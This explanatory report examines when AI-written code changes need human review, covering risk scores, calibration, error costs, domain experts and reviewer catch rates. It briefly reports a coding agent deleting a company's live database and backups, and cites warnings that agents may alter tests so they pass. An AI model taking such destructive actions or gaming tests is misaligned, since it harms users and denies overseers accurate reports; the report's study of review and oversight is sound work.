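Most of Ona's criteria, like Vercel's HIGH categories, identify places where a mistake would be expensive, without showing that one is more likely there. This is sensible for quick sorting, but such a label mixes p with L, the error cost. A company that treated HIGH as a high probability and then multiplied it by a high cost would count the cost twice.

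Meta once used fixed criteria too. During sensitive periods, it blocked changes to folders that experts considered risky. Abreu and colleagues report that the list of folders needed constant upkeep and that this approach also blocked harmless edits to code comments.

### Why a percentile is not a probability

RADAR uses the Diff Risk Score as a percentile. At a threshold of P50, the safest 50% of changes pass this check. The threshold is P50 for agents' changes of a type with a good record, P20 for changes from other automated sources, and P5 by default for people's own changes.

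These numbers rank changes by risk but don't give a failure rate. Half of any company's changes are in the safest 50%, however good or bad its code is. Nobody can use "P50" in the formula R/(dL) until they have counted how often those changes fail.

In the test results from Abreu and colleagues, the riskiest half of changes contained 88.5% of the 305 incidents. That leaves about 35 incidents among the 90,526 changes in the safest half, or one in 2,600. The table compares this rate with those of two other groups and shows how large the loss from a bad change would have to be to justify a $60 review that catches half of the bad changes.

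| Group of changes | Share causing an incident | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safest half | 0.039% | $310,000 |
| Meta's riskiest 5% | 0.88% | $13,600 |
| Safest half where 5% of all changes cause incidents | 1.15% | $10,400 |

The last row uses the incident rate that Kurup and colleagues found at Prime Video and assumes that a ranking works as well there as at Meta. The safest half of Prime Video's code changes would then be riskier than the riskiest 5% of Meta's. The two companies may define incidents differently, which is another reason not to copy a percentile from one company to another.

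Each figure in the table is an average for its group. A change at the 49th percentile is probably riskier than one at the 1st, so a company should also check the changes just below its cut-off.

The figures for Meta probably also understate the risk of skipping review. Meta's changes normally went through human review before they went live, so the incident records contain only the bad changes that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch a share d of the bad changes, the observed rate is (1 − d)p, and the company has to divide it by 1 − d to get p. If d is one half, the risk for the safest half of Meta's changes doubles to 0.078%, and a review is worth its cost once the loss from a bad change exceeds about $155,000. A company therefore can't fully determine p from incident records until it knows d or has let some changes go live unreviewed.

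### Turning a score into a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of changes with that score that turn out to be bad. With a calibrated score, about 20% of the changes scored 20% turn out to be bad. In symbols, P(bad | score = s) = s for every s.

Meta's raw score runs from 0 to 1, but it is unlikely to be a true probability because of how Abreu and colleagues trained the model. Because incidents were so rare, the researchers removed harmless examples until one training example in six was bad, compared with about one change in 600 in the test data. Even if the model learned the training examples perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of only about 0.8%. The ranking can still be excellent, because correcting for this difference lowers the scores without changing their order.

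Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured the calibration of three published defect predictors. They grouped predictions with similar scores, compared each group's average score with its actual defect rate, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, a group with an average score of 20% and a defect rate of 12% has a gap of 8 percentage points. One deep-learning predictor was off by 33 to 35 points on average. A simple logistic regression based on the number of lines added was the best calibrated, off by 3 points on one dataset and 9 on the other.

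The usual fix is to adjust the scores using a separate set of changes whose outcomes are known. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. It greatly improved the two worst predictors but barely improved the best one. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, gave mixed results.

A small average gap between predicted and actual risk isn't enough when failures are rare. According to Liu and colleagues, roughly two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages, so an error of 2 percentage points would be ten times that rate. A predictor that gave every change a risk of 0.2% would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for choosing which ones to review. A company should therefore check that its predictor ranks bad changes as riskier than good ones, and that its probabilities are accurate near the review threshold.

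Labels and checklists also need to be checked against outcomes. An 8 out of 10 from Meta's reviewing model doesn't mean an 80% chance that the change is safe, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that score go wrong. A company can estimate this by tracking similar changes after release. If none of n changes fails, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Meeting the 2.4% threshold for the $5,000 feature therefore takes 125 changes without a failure, while the 0.024% threshold for the $500,000 payments change takes 12,500.

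RADAR similarly requires each of its agents' runbooks to have landed a minimum number of changes in the past 60 days, with no incidents and few reverts or rejections. This record is less useful for predicting bad changes once the agent or its instructions change. Trained models also go out of date. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on changes from 2022 and 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code, and expected to retrain them periodically.

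### Mentioning the costs changes the estimate

An AI reviewer's estimates are harder to calibrate if they change with the stated costs. In the experiment by Kudum and colleagues described in the previous section, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points.

The patches came from an AI agent's attempts at 360 problems in open-source Python projects, with one passing and one failing patch for each problem. The 15,792 responses came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool.

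The reviewers did use relevant information, lowering their estimates by 9 to 24 points when the instructions gave the overall failure rate as 10% instead of 50%. Telling them that a bad approval would have worse consequences should not have changed their estimates, but in a controlled comparison three of the four reported *lower* risk, by about 7 to 10 points on average. Grok's estimates rose in some cases and fell in others, with little change on average. A stern warning about bad approvals could therefore make a dangerous change look safer.

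Kudum and colleagues measured the damage from wrong decisions by assigning a loss of 10 to approving a failing patch and 1 to rejecting a passing one. Rejecting both patches for a problem always gives a loss of 1, so any reviewer with an average loss per problem above 1 would have done better by rejecting everything.

| AI reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Code applies the 10:1 rule to the same estimates | Code applies the 10:1 rule to estimates given under equal costs |
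|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Applying the rule exactly, in ordinary code, reduced losses only a little when the models made their estimates under the high-cost instructions, so most of the extra loss came from the estimates. GPT-5.5 had the worst losses even though it judged risk best when the instructions didn't mention costs. In that setting, it picked the better patch of a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 54.5% to 63.5% for the other models and 50% for guessing.

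The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the rule got close to 1 by approving at most 2.25% of the patches. The pipeline that added a second model's score, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, had losses of 0.69 to 0.85 when both kinds of error were weighted equally, clearly better than rejecting everything. At 10:1, neither the full pipeline nor simpler versions that used only one of the scores approved any patches.

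The balanced sample made approval at 10:1 unusually hard. Half of its patches fail, so the evidence has to favour a patch by ten to one to bring its risk under the 9.1% limit. If only 5% failed, an average patch would be under the limit before anyone reviewed it. The comparisons between instructions don't depend on the failure rate in the same way.

The outcomes were also only test results, which don't show whether a patch is secure or easy to maintain. In at least one case, a legitimate alternative solution failed the tests. The reviewers saw the problem, the patch and some surrounding code, but had no tools, while an agent like Ona's can run the program. The experiment also changed the stated cost and the stated threshold together, so it can't show which affected the estimates.

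### Estimate the risk first, then apply the costs

Keeping the costs in a separate program also lets the company calibrate the model's estimate against real outcomes before the program compares it with R/(dL).

Code also combines evidence better than reviewers do. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at 20%, and a second model that is right 80% of the time issues a warning. The warning multiplies the odds of failure by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the risk to 50%. Kudum and colleagues compared this calculation with the reviewers' own revised estimates, for four reviewers and three levels of reliability. The calculation was more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations.

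Kudum and colleagues accept that a single prompt might work if it keeps estimating the probability separate from weighing the costs. A company can test its system by giving it the same code changes with different stated costs. If the estimates vary more than they do when the same prompt runs twice, the stated costs are affecting them.

Vercel's classifier is instructed to lean towards false HIGHs, so its instructions already include a judgement about which mistakes are worse. That is a reasonable way to be cautious, but if Vercel later decided that mistakes in one product mattered twice as much, it would have to rewrite the instructions and check the labels again. If the probability of a bad change were estimated separately, Vercel could change L in the program and keep using every stored probability.

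## What would a bad change cost, and where do domain experts come in?

A company that keeps its costs in a separate program still has to enter the numbers. L, the loss if a bad change goes live, depends on who uses the software and for what, so it is often hard to estimate from the edited lines.

### The parts of error cost

Some damage builds up until somebody stops it, and some remains after the fix. A rough formula for both is:

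**L = (harm per hour × hours until the fix) + cost of repair + harm that the repair can't undo.**

Suppose a faulty discount rule costs a shop $500 an hour. If an alarm goes off and engineers fix the rule within two hours, the shop loses $1,000 in sales. If nobody notices for three weeks, it loses $252,000, although the faulty line is the same. Different people know different parts of the answer:

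| Part of the cost | What the company needs to know | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many users and other systems depend on this code? | Product managers, operations engineers |
| Time to notice | Would an alarm sound or a customer complain? | Support staff, operations engineers, users |
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Database administrators, finance or clinical staff |
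| Legal and safety harm | Could the fault injure someone or break a law or contract? | Lawyers, clinicians, safety engineers |
| Lost understanding | Could anyone repair this code in a year? | The team that maintains it |

Whether a change can be undone often depends on facts outside the program. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS's founder spent hours with customers rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

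The agent ran a direct command, so reviewing finished changes would not have stopped it. But a faulty database migration can destroy records just as thoroughly. The loss was so large because the newer backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and a reviewer could not have learned this from the application's code.

Accepting code without understanding it can also cause problems later. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly accepted working code that they could not explain, and one compared it to a landmine. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) notes that gaps in understanding can stay hidden until somebody has to change the code or deal with an incident.

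Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the effect on a small scale. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20% faster. If the speed difference held in an outage costing $10,000 an hour, a four-hour repair in familiar code would take five hours in generated code and cost $10,000 more. The tasks were single functions that participants produced in the same session, so the figure for a large system could be quite different.

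Unlike the other parts, lost understanding does harm even when the change is sound, so a company shouldn't multiply it by p. It can instead subtract from R the value of any understanding a review preserves, as it can with the value of shared knowledge.

### Size is a poor guide to cost

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) compares two changes at Rewind, which backs up other companies' online data. One is a 12-line database migration that adds an index (a structure that speeds up searches) to a table of 50 million rows. It can lock the table and bring down the live system. The other is a 3,000-line change that regenerates an API client (the code one program uses to call another) from an updated specification. North considers it practically risk-free. A rule based on line counts would send the client change to a human reviewer instead of the migration.

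North's claim that a change's risk has almost nothing to do with its line count is fair for L but too strong for p, since the amount of changed code helped predict bad changes at Prime Video. Size also affects d, because reviewers lose track of very large edits. For that reason, Rewind doesn't ask its AI to review changes of more than about 10,000 lines.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, seems to take the opposite view. *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that the company's reviewing agent won't approve large changes and tells engineers to break them up, because small ones are easier to review and roll back. The two policies are compatible as long as nobody assumes a mistake in a small change will do little harm. Intercom's agent once flagged a one-line edit to displayed text. Engineers thought it was a false alarm until they saw that the new wording contradicted a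 validation rule elsewhere in the code.

The 12 lines in North's example would be harmless on a table of 500 rows. A reviewer who doesn't know the table's size can't tell whether the edit is routine or would cause an outage. The engineer who runs the database probably knows the size without looking.

### A rule that ran as built and was still wrong

Hospital software is a harder test of the claim that experts know about harms that the code doesn't show. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in software that uses patients' medication records, mostly to show alerts to clinicians.

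One alert was meant to appear when a patient smoked and was taking nothing to help them quit. The software identified quitting aids from a list of ingredients that included varenicline, which the US drug regulator had approved in 2006 as an oral medicine for quitting smoking. In 2021, the regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The list didn't distinguish between oral medicines and nasal sprays, so the software automatically added the spray when it entered the hospital's drug database. Smokers who used the spray for their eyes no longer triggered the alert, so their doctors weren't prompted to offer treatment.

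The obvious tests would still have passed, because a smoker on no medication triggered the alert and a smoker taking varenicline to quit did not. A reviewer comparing the code with its specification would have found that they matched. One of the researchers found the fault only after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thinking to check the lists.

This supports the claim only in part. Nobody had edited the rule when it went wrong, so a reviewer could have prevented the fault only by asking years earlier for the rule to be limited to oral forms. Several organisations also made the same mistake with timolol, a beta-blocker. Beta-blockers are heart drugs, but doctors also prescribe timolol as eye drops for glaucoma. The organisations' software stopped recommending beta-blockers for heart patients who used the drops. Those organisations surely employed people who knew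 about timolol eye drops, but that knowledge didn't help until somebody applied it to the list.

Another case shows more clearly that the harm can be invisible in the code. One organisation had set its software not to warn about duplicate treatments if the patient took them by different routes. This is sensible for the antifungal drug ketoconazole, because a patient can safely use the shampoo and take the tablets. But the setting also covered anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Adding an anticoagulant injection to a tablet is likely to be a mistake, and the doctor needs the warning. A pharmacist would recognise this danger, but a programmer reading the setting would see a comparison of two routes.

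Clinicians also know which faults will go unnoticed. When an alert wrongly told doctors to monitor drug levels in patients using cyclosporine eye drops, they overrode it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" User comments exposed three of the nine faults, all involving alerts that should not have appeared. Users are unlikely to report an alert they never see, so fixing a missing one can take months. According to a 2016 analysis quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, testing, monitoring and feedback were all inadequate to catch such malfunctions before they reached users.

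An AI reviewer could supply some of this knowledge. The forms a drug is sold in are public, and Intercom's agent already finds contradictions between distant parts of a codebase. Experts are harder to replace for judging how bad a failure would be and for facts that nobody has written down, such as how much a particular clinic relies on an alert.

### Naming what people must always review

Domain experts can contribute before a change is written by specifying what must always be reviewed, estimating how much harm each kind of failure would do, and writing acceptance tests. They can also contribute later by judging the changes sent to them, correcting the software that sorts changes, and examining incidents.

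Rewind has more than 400 repositories and decided that one list of protected files would not suit them all. An edit that is safe in a generated API client may be unsafe in the service that handles customers' credentials. An AI scanned each repository for sensitive code, such as code that keeps customers' data separate, and proposed a list of files and folders that would always need human review. People then reviewed each repository's list, removed entries that didn't fit and added what the AI had missed. They also decided how large a change to each repository could be before it needed human review.

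The finished lists are in a policy file that the AI reviewers can't override. North doesn't report how long the audit took. At 15 minutes per repository, 400 repositories would take 100 hours. Someone would also have to revisit a list whenever its repository is used for something new.

Rewind also added reviewers for its own domain, using AI agents rather than people. More than a dozen specialists each examine a change for one kind of problem. One checks that backups are correct and runs only on the repositories where that matters. They all work from the same question about L: "If this is wrong in production, what user-facing behavior breaks?" Their instructions include the company's own knowledge, such as what a leak between customers looks like in its code and why a change to how long backups are kept may be irreversible.

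Writing such instructions doesn't require many people. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), researchers at Siemens interviewed two specialists and turned their knowledge into rules for an agent that draws charts of engineering data. They cite earlier work holding that one to three experts are enough for a coherent knowledge base. Coherent rules can still leave out something important, as the ingredient lists did.

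### Putting a cost on each kind of failure

It is more useful to ask an expert "If we invoiced every German customer 1% too much for a week, what would it cost to put right?" than "How severe is a billing fault?" The expert can only answer the second question with an adjective or a score, but the answer to the first is a sum of money, which the company can use as L.

Researchers who study harm from AI use formal methods to get such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and estimate the answer, and their estimates are then aggregated. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Because the experts may never have estimated a probability before, the organisers give them calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning.

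*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to create malware with help from AI systems of five different ability levels. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, so that everybody started from the same figure. They split the experts into two groups because some members' opinions tend to go unused in groups of more than five. At that rate, a group of five would spend ten person-hours on five estimates, which is practical for a dozen kinds of failure but not for every change.

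Estimates about future malware are hard for anyone to check. A software company can check its experts' estimates more easily, because it learns what some of its failures cost and can correct the experts' figures.

Hospitals and manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) instead. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores to imitate an expected loss, with severity standing in for L, likelihood for p and difficulty of detection for 1 − d.

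*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that multiplying the scores is unsound because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second to only 216. A company can use severity scores to decide which failures to discuss first, but it can't use them in R/(dL).

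Carmakers have introduced a lookup table that replaces the multiplication and gives severity the most weight. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) tried the table on 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres met about once a month for roughly three years. They found it easier to agree on severity and frequency than on how likely a failure was to be detected. If the same is true of software, a company should ask its experts about L and measure the catch rate some other way.

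The table marked seven failures for action, compared with 30 under the older method. Rangel and colleagues conclude that disagreement between scorers affected the table less, but their counts cast doubt on this. When they used the highest score anyone gave instead of the average, the table's count rose from 8 to 38, while the older method's rose only from 24 to 30. The seven did not include a collision between the machine and a patient, which had a severity of 9.

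Experts can record how serious a failure would be when they write a rule, so others don't have to guess later. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists proposed alert rules, and a wider group that included physicians and medical biologists validated each rule and decided how critical it was. A software company could likewise have an expert estimate how much harm a bad change to its refund code would do, then apply that estimate to every later change to that code.

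### Writing tests that define a correct result

An acceptance test checks that software does what its users need. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) warns that agents may also alter a test to make it pass, and recommends checking results against facts that the code's author can't fake. In many fields, an expert has to supply those facts.

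Tax software is hard to test because working out the right tax for a household can require interpreting the law, so testers may have no correct answer to compare with the program's. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that compare taxpayers instead. For instance, if two people differ only in income, the one who earns more should owe at least as much tax as the other.

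A program that charges everybody a flat 12% passes that test. Under the US rules in their example, a single person with $20,000 of taxable income owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, or $2,168. The flat-rate program charges $2,400. A tax expert knows that the rate changes at $11,600 and can ask for a test on each side of that threshold. An extra $1,000 of income should add $100 of tax just below it and $120 just above it, but the faulty program adds $120 both times.

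Similar mistakes have reached taxpayers. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues cite one program that misapplied the rules for a tax credit for working people, and another that blocked eligible people from claiming health-insurance credits. Experts also have to repeat their work as tax law changes. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an open-source tax program's code was not updated correctly for new legislation.

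Experts who don't program can read tests written in a restricted form of everyday language. In *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), an AI drafted such tests for an automotive software company, and 95% were judged helpful. Correcting a draft takes less time than writing a test from scratch, though a helpful draft may omit an important case.

Lawyers can be more closely involved when the code is written in Catala, a programming language in which the text of a law appears beside the code that carries it out. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that this lets programmers and lawyers translate the law into code together. *Catala* (2021) reports that when the language's developers used it to write France's family benefit rules, they found a discrepancy with an existing program. Working this way takes much more of a lawyer's time than correcting a few tests, so it makes most sense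 for rules that affect many people.

### Judging changes and learning from mistakes

Once the rules are in place, experts may still have to judge individual changes. Companies often send these to code owners, the people or teams who must approve changes to certain files. Rewind merges more than 1,000 changes a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing 5% of 1,000 changes would take experts about eight hours a month, and reviewing 30% would take 50 hours.

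Some domain experts can judge a change without reading the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a woman with no formal software training who runs a healthcare practice's software, all of it built by agents. She tries each change in staging, a private copy of the system, before approving it for live use. She could tell whether a scheduling page behaved as intended, but not whether a backup was usable.

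For that she depended on automatic checks, some of which misled her. Several backup monitors checked only that steps in the process had happened, not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it left out any check that never ran. She began testing the checks by deliberately recreating a failure and making sure the check caught it. This is a single case, and she helped design the process, but it suggests that a clinic needs an expert in its systems as well as one in its work.

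Explaining code in plain language doesn't ensure that domain experts will catch its mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of an AI's analyses of sales data. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to whoever found the most. Most participants still didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, even though the effect of holidays on sales is basic marketing knowledge.

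Participants spotted explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In one case, the AI had tested a single price instead of a range. Eight of nine people noticed this simple flaw when the explanation came in separate steps, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. Listing alternative methods beside each step cut the number to four of nine. An expert probably does better with a list of things to look for, such as holidays, than with a general request to find errors. The same weakness could affect an audit like Rewind's, since people reading an AI's list may remove bad entries more readily than they notice missing ones.

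Experts can also correct the software that sorts changes. At Rewind, engineers react to the AI's review comments with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a thinking face. Software gathers the reactions into a weekly digest, and engineering managers and technical leads take turns reading it, which takes about 30 minutes. The reader decides which kinds of comment to keep or suppress and whether to retire an AI reviewer's instructions. Each decision becomes a code change that a person reviews, and a suppression expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again. Intercom's engineers similarly mark comments as helpful or unhelpful.

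These reactions help reduce false alarms, but when the AI misses a fault, it leaves no comment to react to. Jarmak recommends that people label samples of both the cases software flagged and those it let through, including some where a miss is likely. An expert could add a review of three or four auto-approved changes to the half hour spent on Rewind's digest.

Incidents reveal other misses. Rewind's software links each incident report to any AI approval of the change involved. An expert can then look for the same fault elsewhere and assess the harm, which lets the company correct its estimate of L. Wright and colleagues found that drug lists are frequently wrong when they contain both a form that acts on the whole body, such as tablets, and one that doesn't, such as eye drops. They recommend searching for all such lists. One incident can therefore lead to a check that software repeats whenever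 a new drug arrives.

### When experts disagree, exaggerate or run out of time

Experts often disagree about risk. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre each scored 34 possible failures on their own. For half of the failures, at least one of the three scores differed by more than five points between staff members, and they had to settle the final figures in a meeting.

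Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for review decisions. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of being bad, a review costs $60 and reviewers catch half of the bad changes. Review is then worthwhile if L is above $6,000. If two experts put the loss at $20,000 and $2 million, review is worthwhile on either estimate. If they say $2,000 and $20,000, it is worthwhile only on the higher one, so the company has a reason to look into the difference. Both experts may be right about different products, just as some of the disagreement among the Canadian physicists came from differences in their centres' equipment and procedures.

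Another objection is that people exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to score possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, while staff had recorded similar incidents as causing minor harm or none. Neither team had listed the kinds of failure behind nine of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most common failure.

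The teams may have been imagining the worst outcome, whereas the reports recorded what happened. Twenty-two reports are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. But L should be an average over all outcomes, so a company has to ask its experts how often the worst case would occur and how bad it would be. The company can also give each department a fixed number of review hours. A billing team that calls all its changes critical would then use up its own hours instead of taking them from other teams.

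The shortage of experts is harder to get around. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, hospitals invited 70 staff to join the scoring teams, and 14 took part. When the researchers asked the other 56 to comment on the results, three replied. Experts are more useful writing rules, tests and estimates of the damage a bad change could do than judging changes one by one, because a single rule, test or estimate can apply to thousands of changes.

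AI could also stand in for some experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as members of an expert panel and argues that they could make structured estimates practical to repeat whenever conditions change. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to explore the idea but worried about how little evidence supports it. Human panels also differ from one another, so agreement with one panel wouldn't prove that the models are right. For now, it seems safer to let AI draft a list or an estimate for experts to correct, as Rewind did with its protected paths.

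Experts who review only the exceptions may lose their feel for how the system normally behaves. Jarmak cites a 1983 paper in which Bainbridge warned that this happens to operators in industrial control rooms who step in only when something goes wrong. Nobody has measured this effect in code review, but it is another reason to show experts a few ordinary changes each week.

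## How many bad changes does a human reviewer catch?

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the problem. Under the cost formula, a review is worth its price when the catch rate, d, is above R/(pL), where R is the price of the review, p is the probability that the change is bad, and L is the loss it would cause. If a feature has a 5% risk of causing a $5,000 loss, a $60 review is worth its price only if reviewers catch more than 24% of bad changes. If the loss would be $500,000, catching one in 400 is enough.

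The catch rate is hard to measure because some bad changes are never discovered. Suppose a company's reviewers stopped 30 bad changes last year and another 30 caused trouble after release. The catch rate appears to be 50%, but if 40 more are doing damage that nobody has noticed, it is really 30%. Researchers address this by planting faults in code, so that they know how many there are, or by tracing known bugs back to the changes that introduced them.

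### Experiments with planted faults

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the newest experiment with planted faults, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at a part when it carried the label, up to 60% longer for complex code, and scanned it just as closely. So reviewers don't seem to approve AI-written code without checking it, at least in a one-hour session with an eye tracker. The study didn't count how many faults they found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped them find any.

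*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists as future work controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among reviewers of AI-written changes. The most recent detection rate comes from an experiment on ordinary programs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. Those working without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems.

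That isn't quite the catch rate in the formula, because most of the planted problems (64% in the Python programs and 78% in the Java ones) made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it give wrong results. The programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, were also ones that any experienced developer could understand.

Some of the developers started from a GPT-4 review, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. They also ended up with a median of 50%. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, looked mainly at the places it had pointed to, and added hardly any of the planted problems it had missed. Today's AI reviewers find more, but people who read an AI's comments first may still search less widely for what it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own.

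Older experiments on security flaws suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on what reviewers are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a change containing two vulnerabilities. Those asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect them. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the change, made no significant further difference.

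A warning doesn't always work, though. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review a code change with a planted flaw, in which the program didn't check the data it received from users. After the first review, they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Sixty people still didn't find it, so at most 59% did.

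Naming the type of danger seems to help reviewers, while a list of faults that AI has already found can narrow their search. So if software sends a change to a person because the change touches passwords, the software should show the reviewer that reason.

### Bugs that got past the reviewers

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 real bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught 500 of the bugs before merging, and the other 500 were found after merging. The researchers traced each bug to the change that introduced it, then gave the changes to AI reviewers without saying they contained bugs. An AI reviewer got credit if one of the five comments it ranked as most serious identified the bug. The table shows the results for the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.

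| | AI found the bug | AI missed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers let it through | 321 | 179 |

Human reviewers caught half of these bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The researchers report coming across the two types about equally often while building the benchmark, but they sampled each type separately, so this is weak evidence for a catch rate of 50%. The table also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and counting them would lower the rate.

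The table is more useful for estimating what a person adds after an AI review, which is what d measures when AI reviews every change first. The AI missed 281 bugs, and people had caught 102 of those, or 36%. Together, they caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the AI alone.

If an AI with this record first reviews the feature with a 3% risk of a $5,000 loss, and the agent fixes everything the AI finds, the average saving from a human review falls from $75 to about $15, which is less than the $60 the review costs. For a change that could lose $500,000, human review would still be worthwhile if the risk of that loss before the AI review was above about 0.12%.

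Those figures may understate the value of human review at a private company. On 800 changes from two very large private codebases, AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse, partly because fewer bugs were visible in the edited lines. But AI reviewers are improving quickly. The best detection rate on the open-source changes rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

Yang and colleagues also found that people did better than AI on problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse on severe bugs. If so, human reviewers who catch half of the bugs would prevent less than half of the damage. But the comparison may be unfair to reviewers, because the harm from a bug is visible when users report it and not when a reviewer stops it first.

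A company can estimate how many faults it has missed by having two reviewers check the same changes independently. If the second reviewer finds half of the faults that the first found, the second has probably found about half of all the faults. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

CRBugBench shows how far off this estimate can be. Suppose a company knew only about the 821 bugs that people or the AI caught. The AI found 398 of the 500 bugs that people caught, or 79.6%, so the company would assume that the 719 bugs the AI caught were 79.6% of the total. It would then estimate that there were 903 bugs and that both reviewers had missed 82, when they had actually missed 179. The method is accurate only if the bugs one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find, which was clearly false here. Yang and colleagues recommend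 that companies build a similar benchmark from their own past bugs.

### Signs that reviewers are not looking closely

Few companies have measured what share of bad changes their reviewers catch, so they tend to judge review by how reviewers behave. Vercel, for example, concluded that mandatory review "was already theater". Before the company let low-risk changes skip human review, people approved over half of the changes in its largest codebase without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

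Quick or silent approvals aren't necessarily careless, though. Reviewers who comment mainly on bad changes could approve half of all changes silently and still catch most of the bad ones.

Human review had one clear failure in Vercel's trial of its new policy. The company's classifier labelled an edit to how the site redirects visitors HIGH risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. The edit then caused an incident, and Vercel had to roll it back. Calculating a catch rate would also require a count of the dangerous changes that reviewers stopped.

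Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. These reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

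Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop checking carefully after many uneventful reviews. But if the agents improved, their code would also deserve more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against the idea that better agents explain the change. The researchers can't rule that idea out, though, because they had no measure of code quality.

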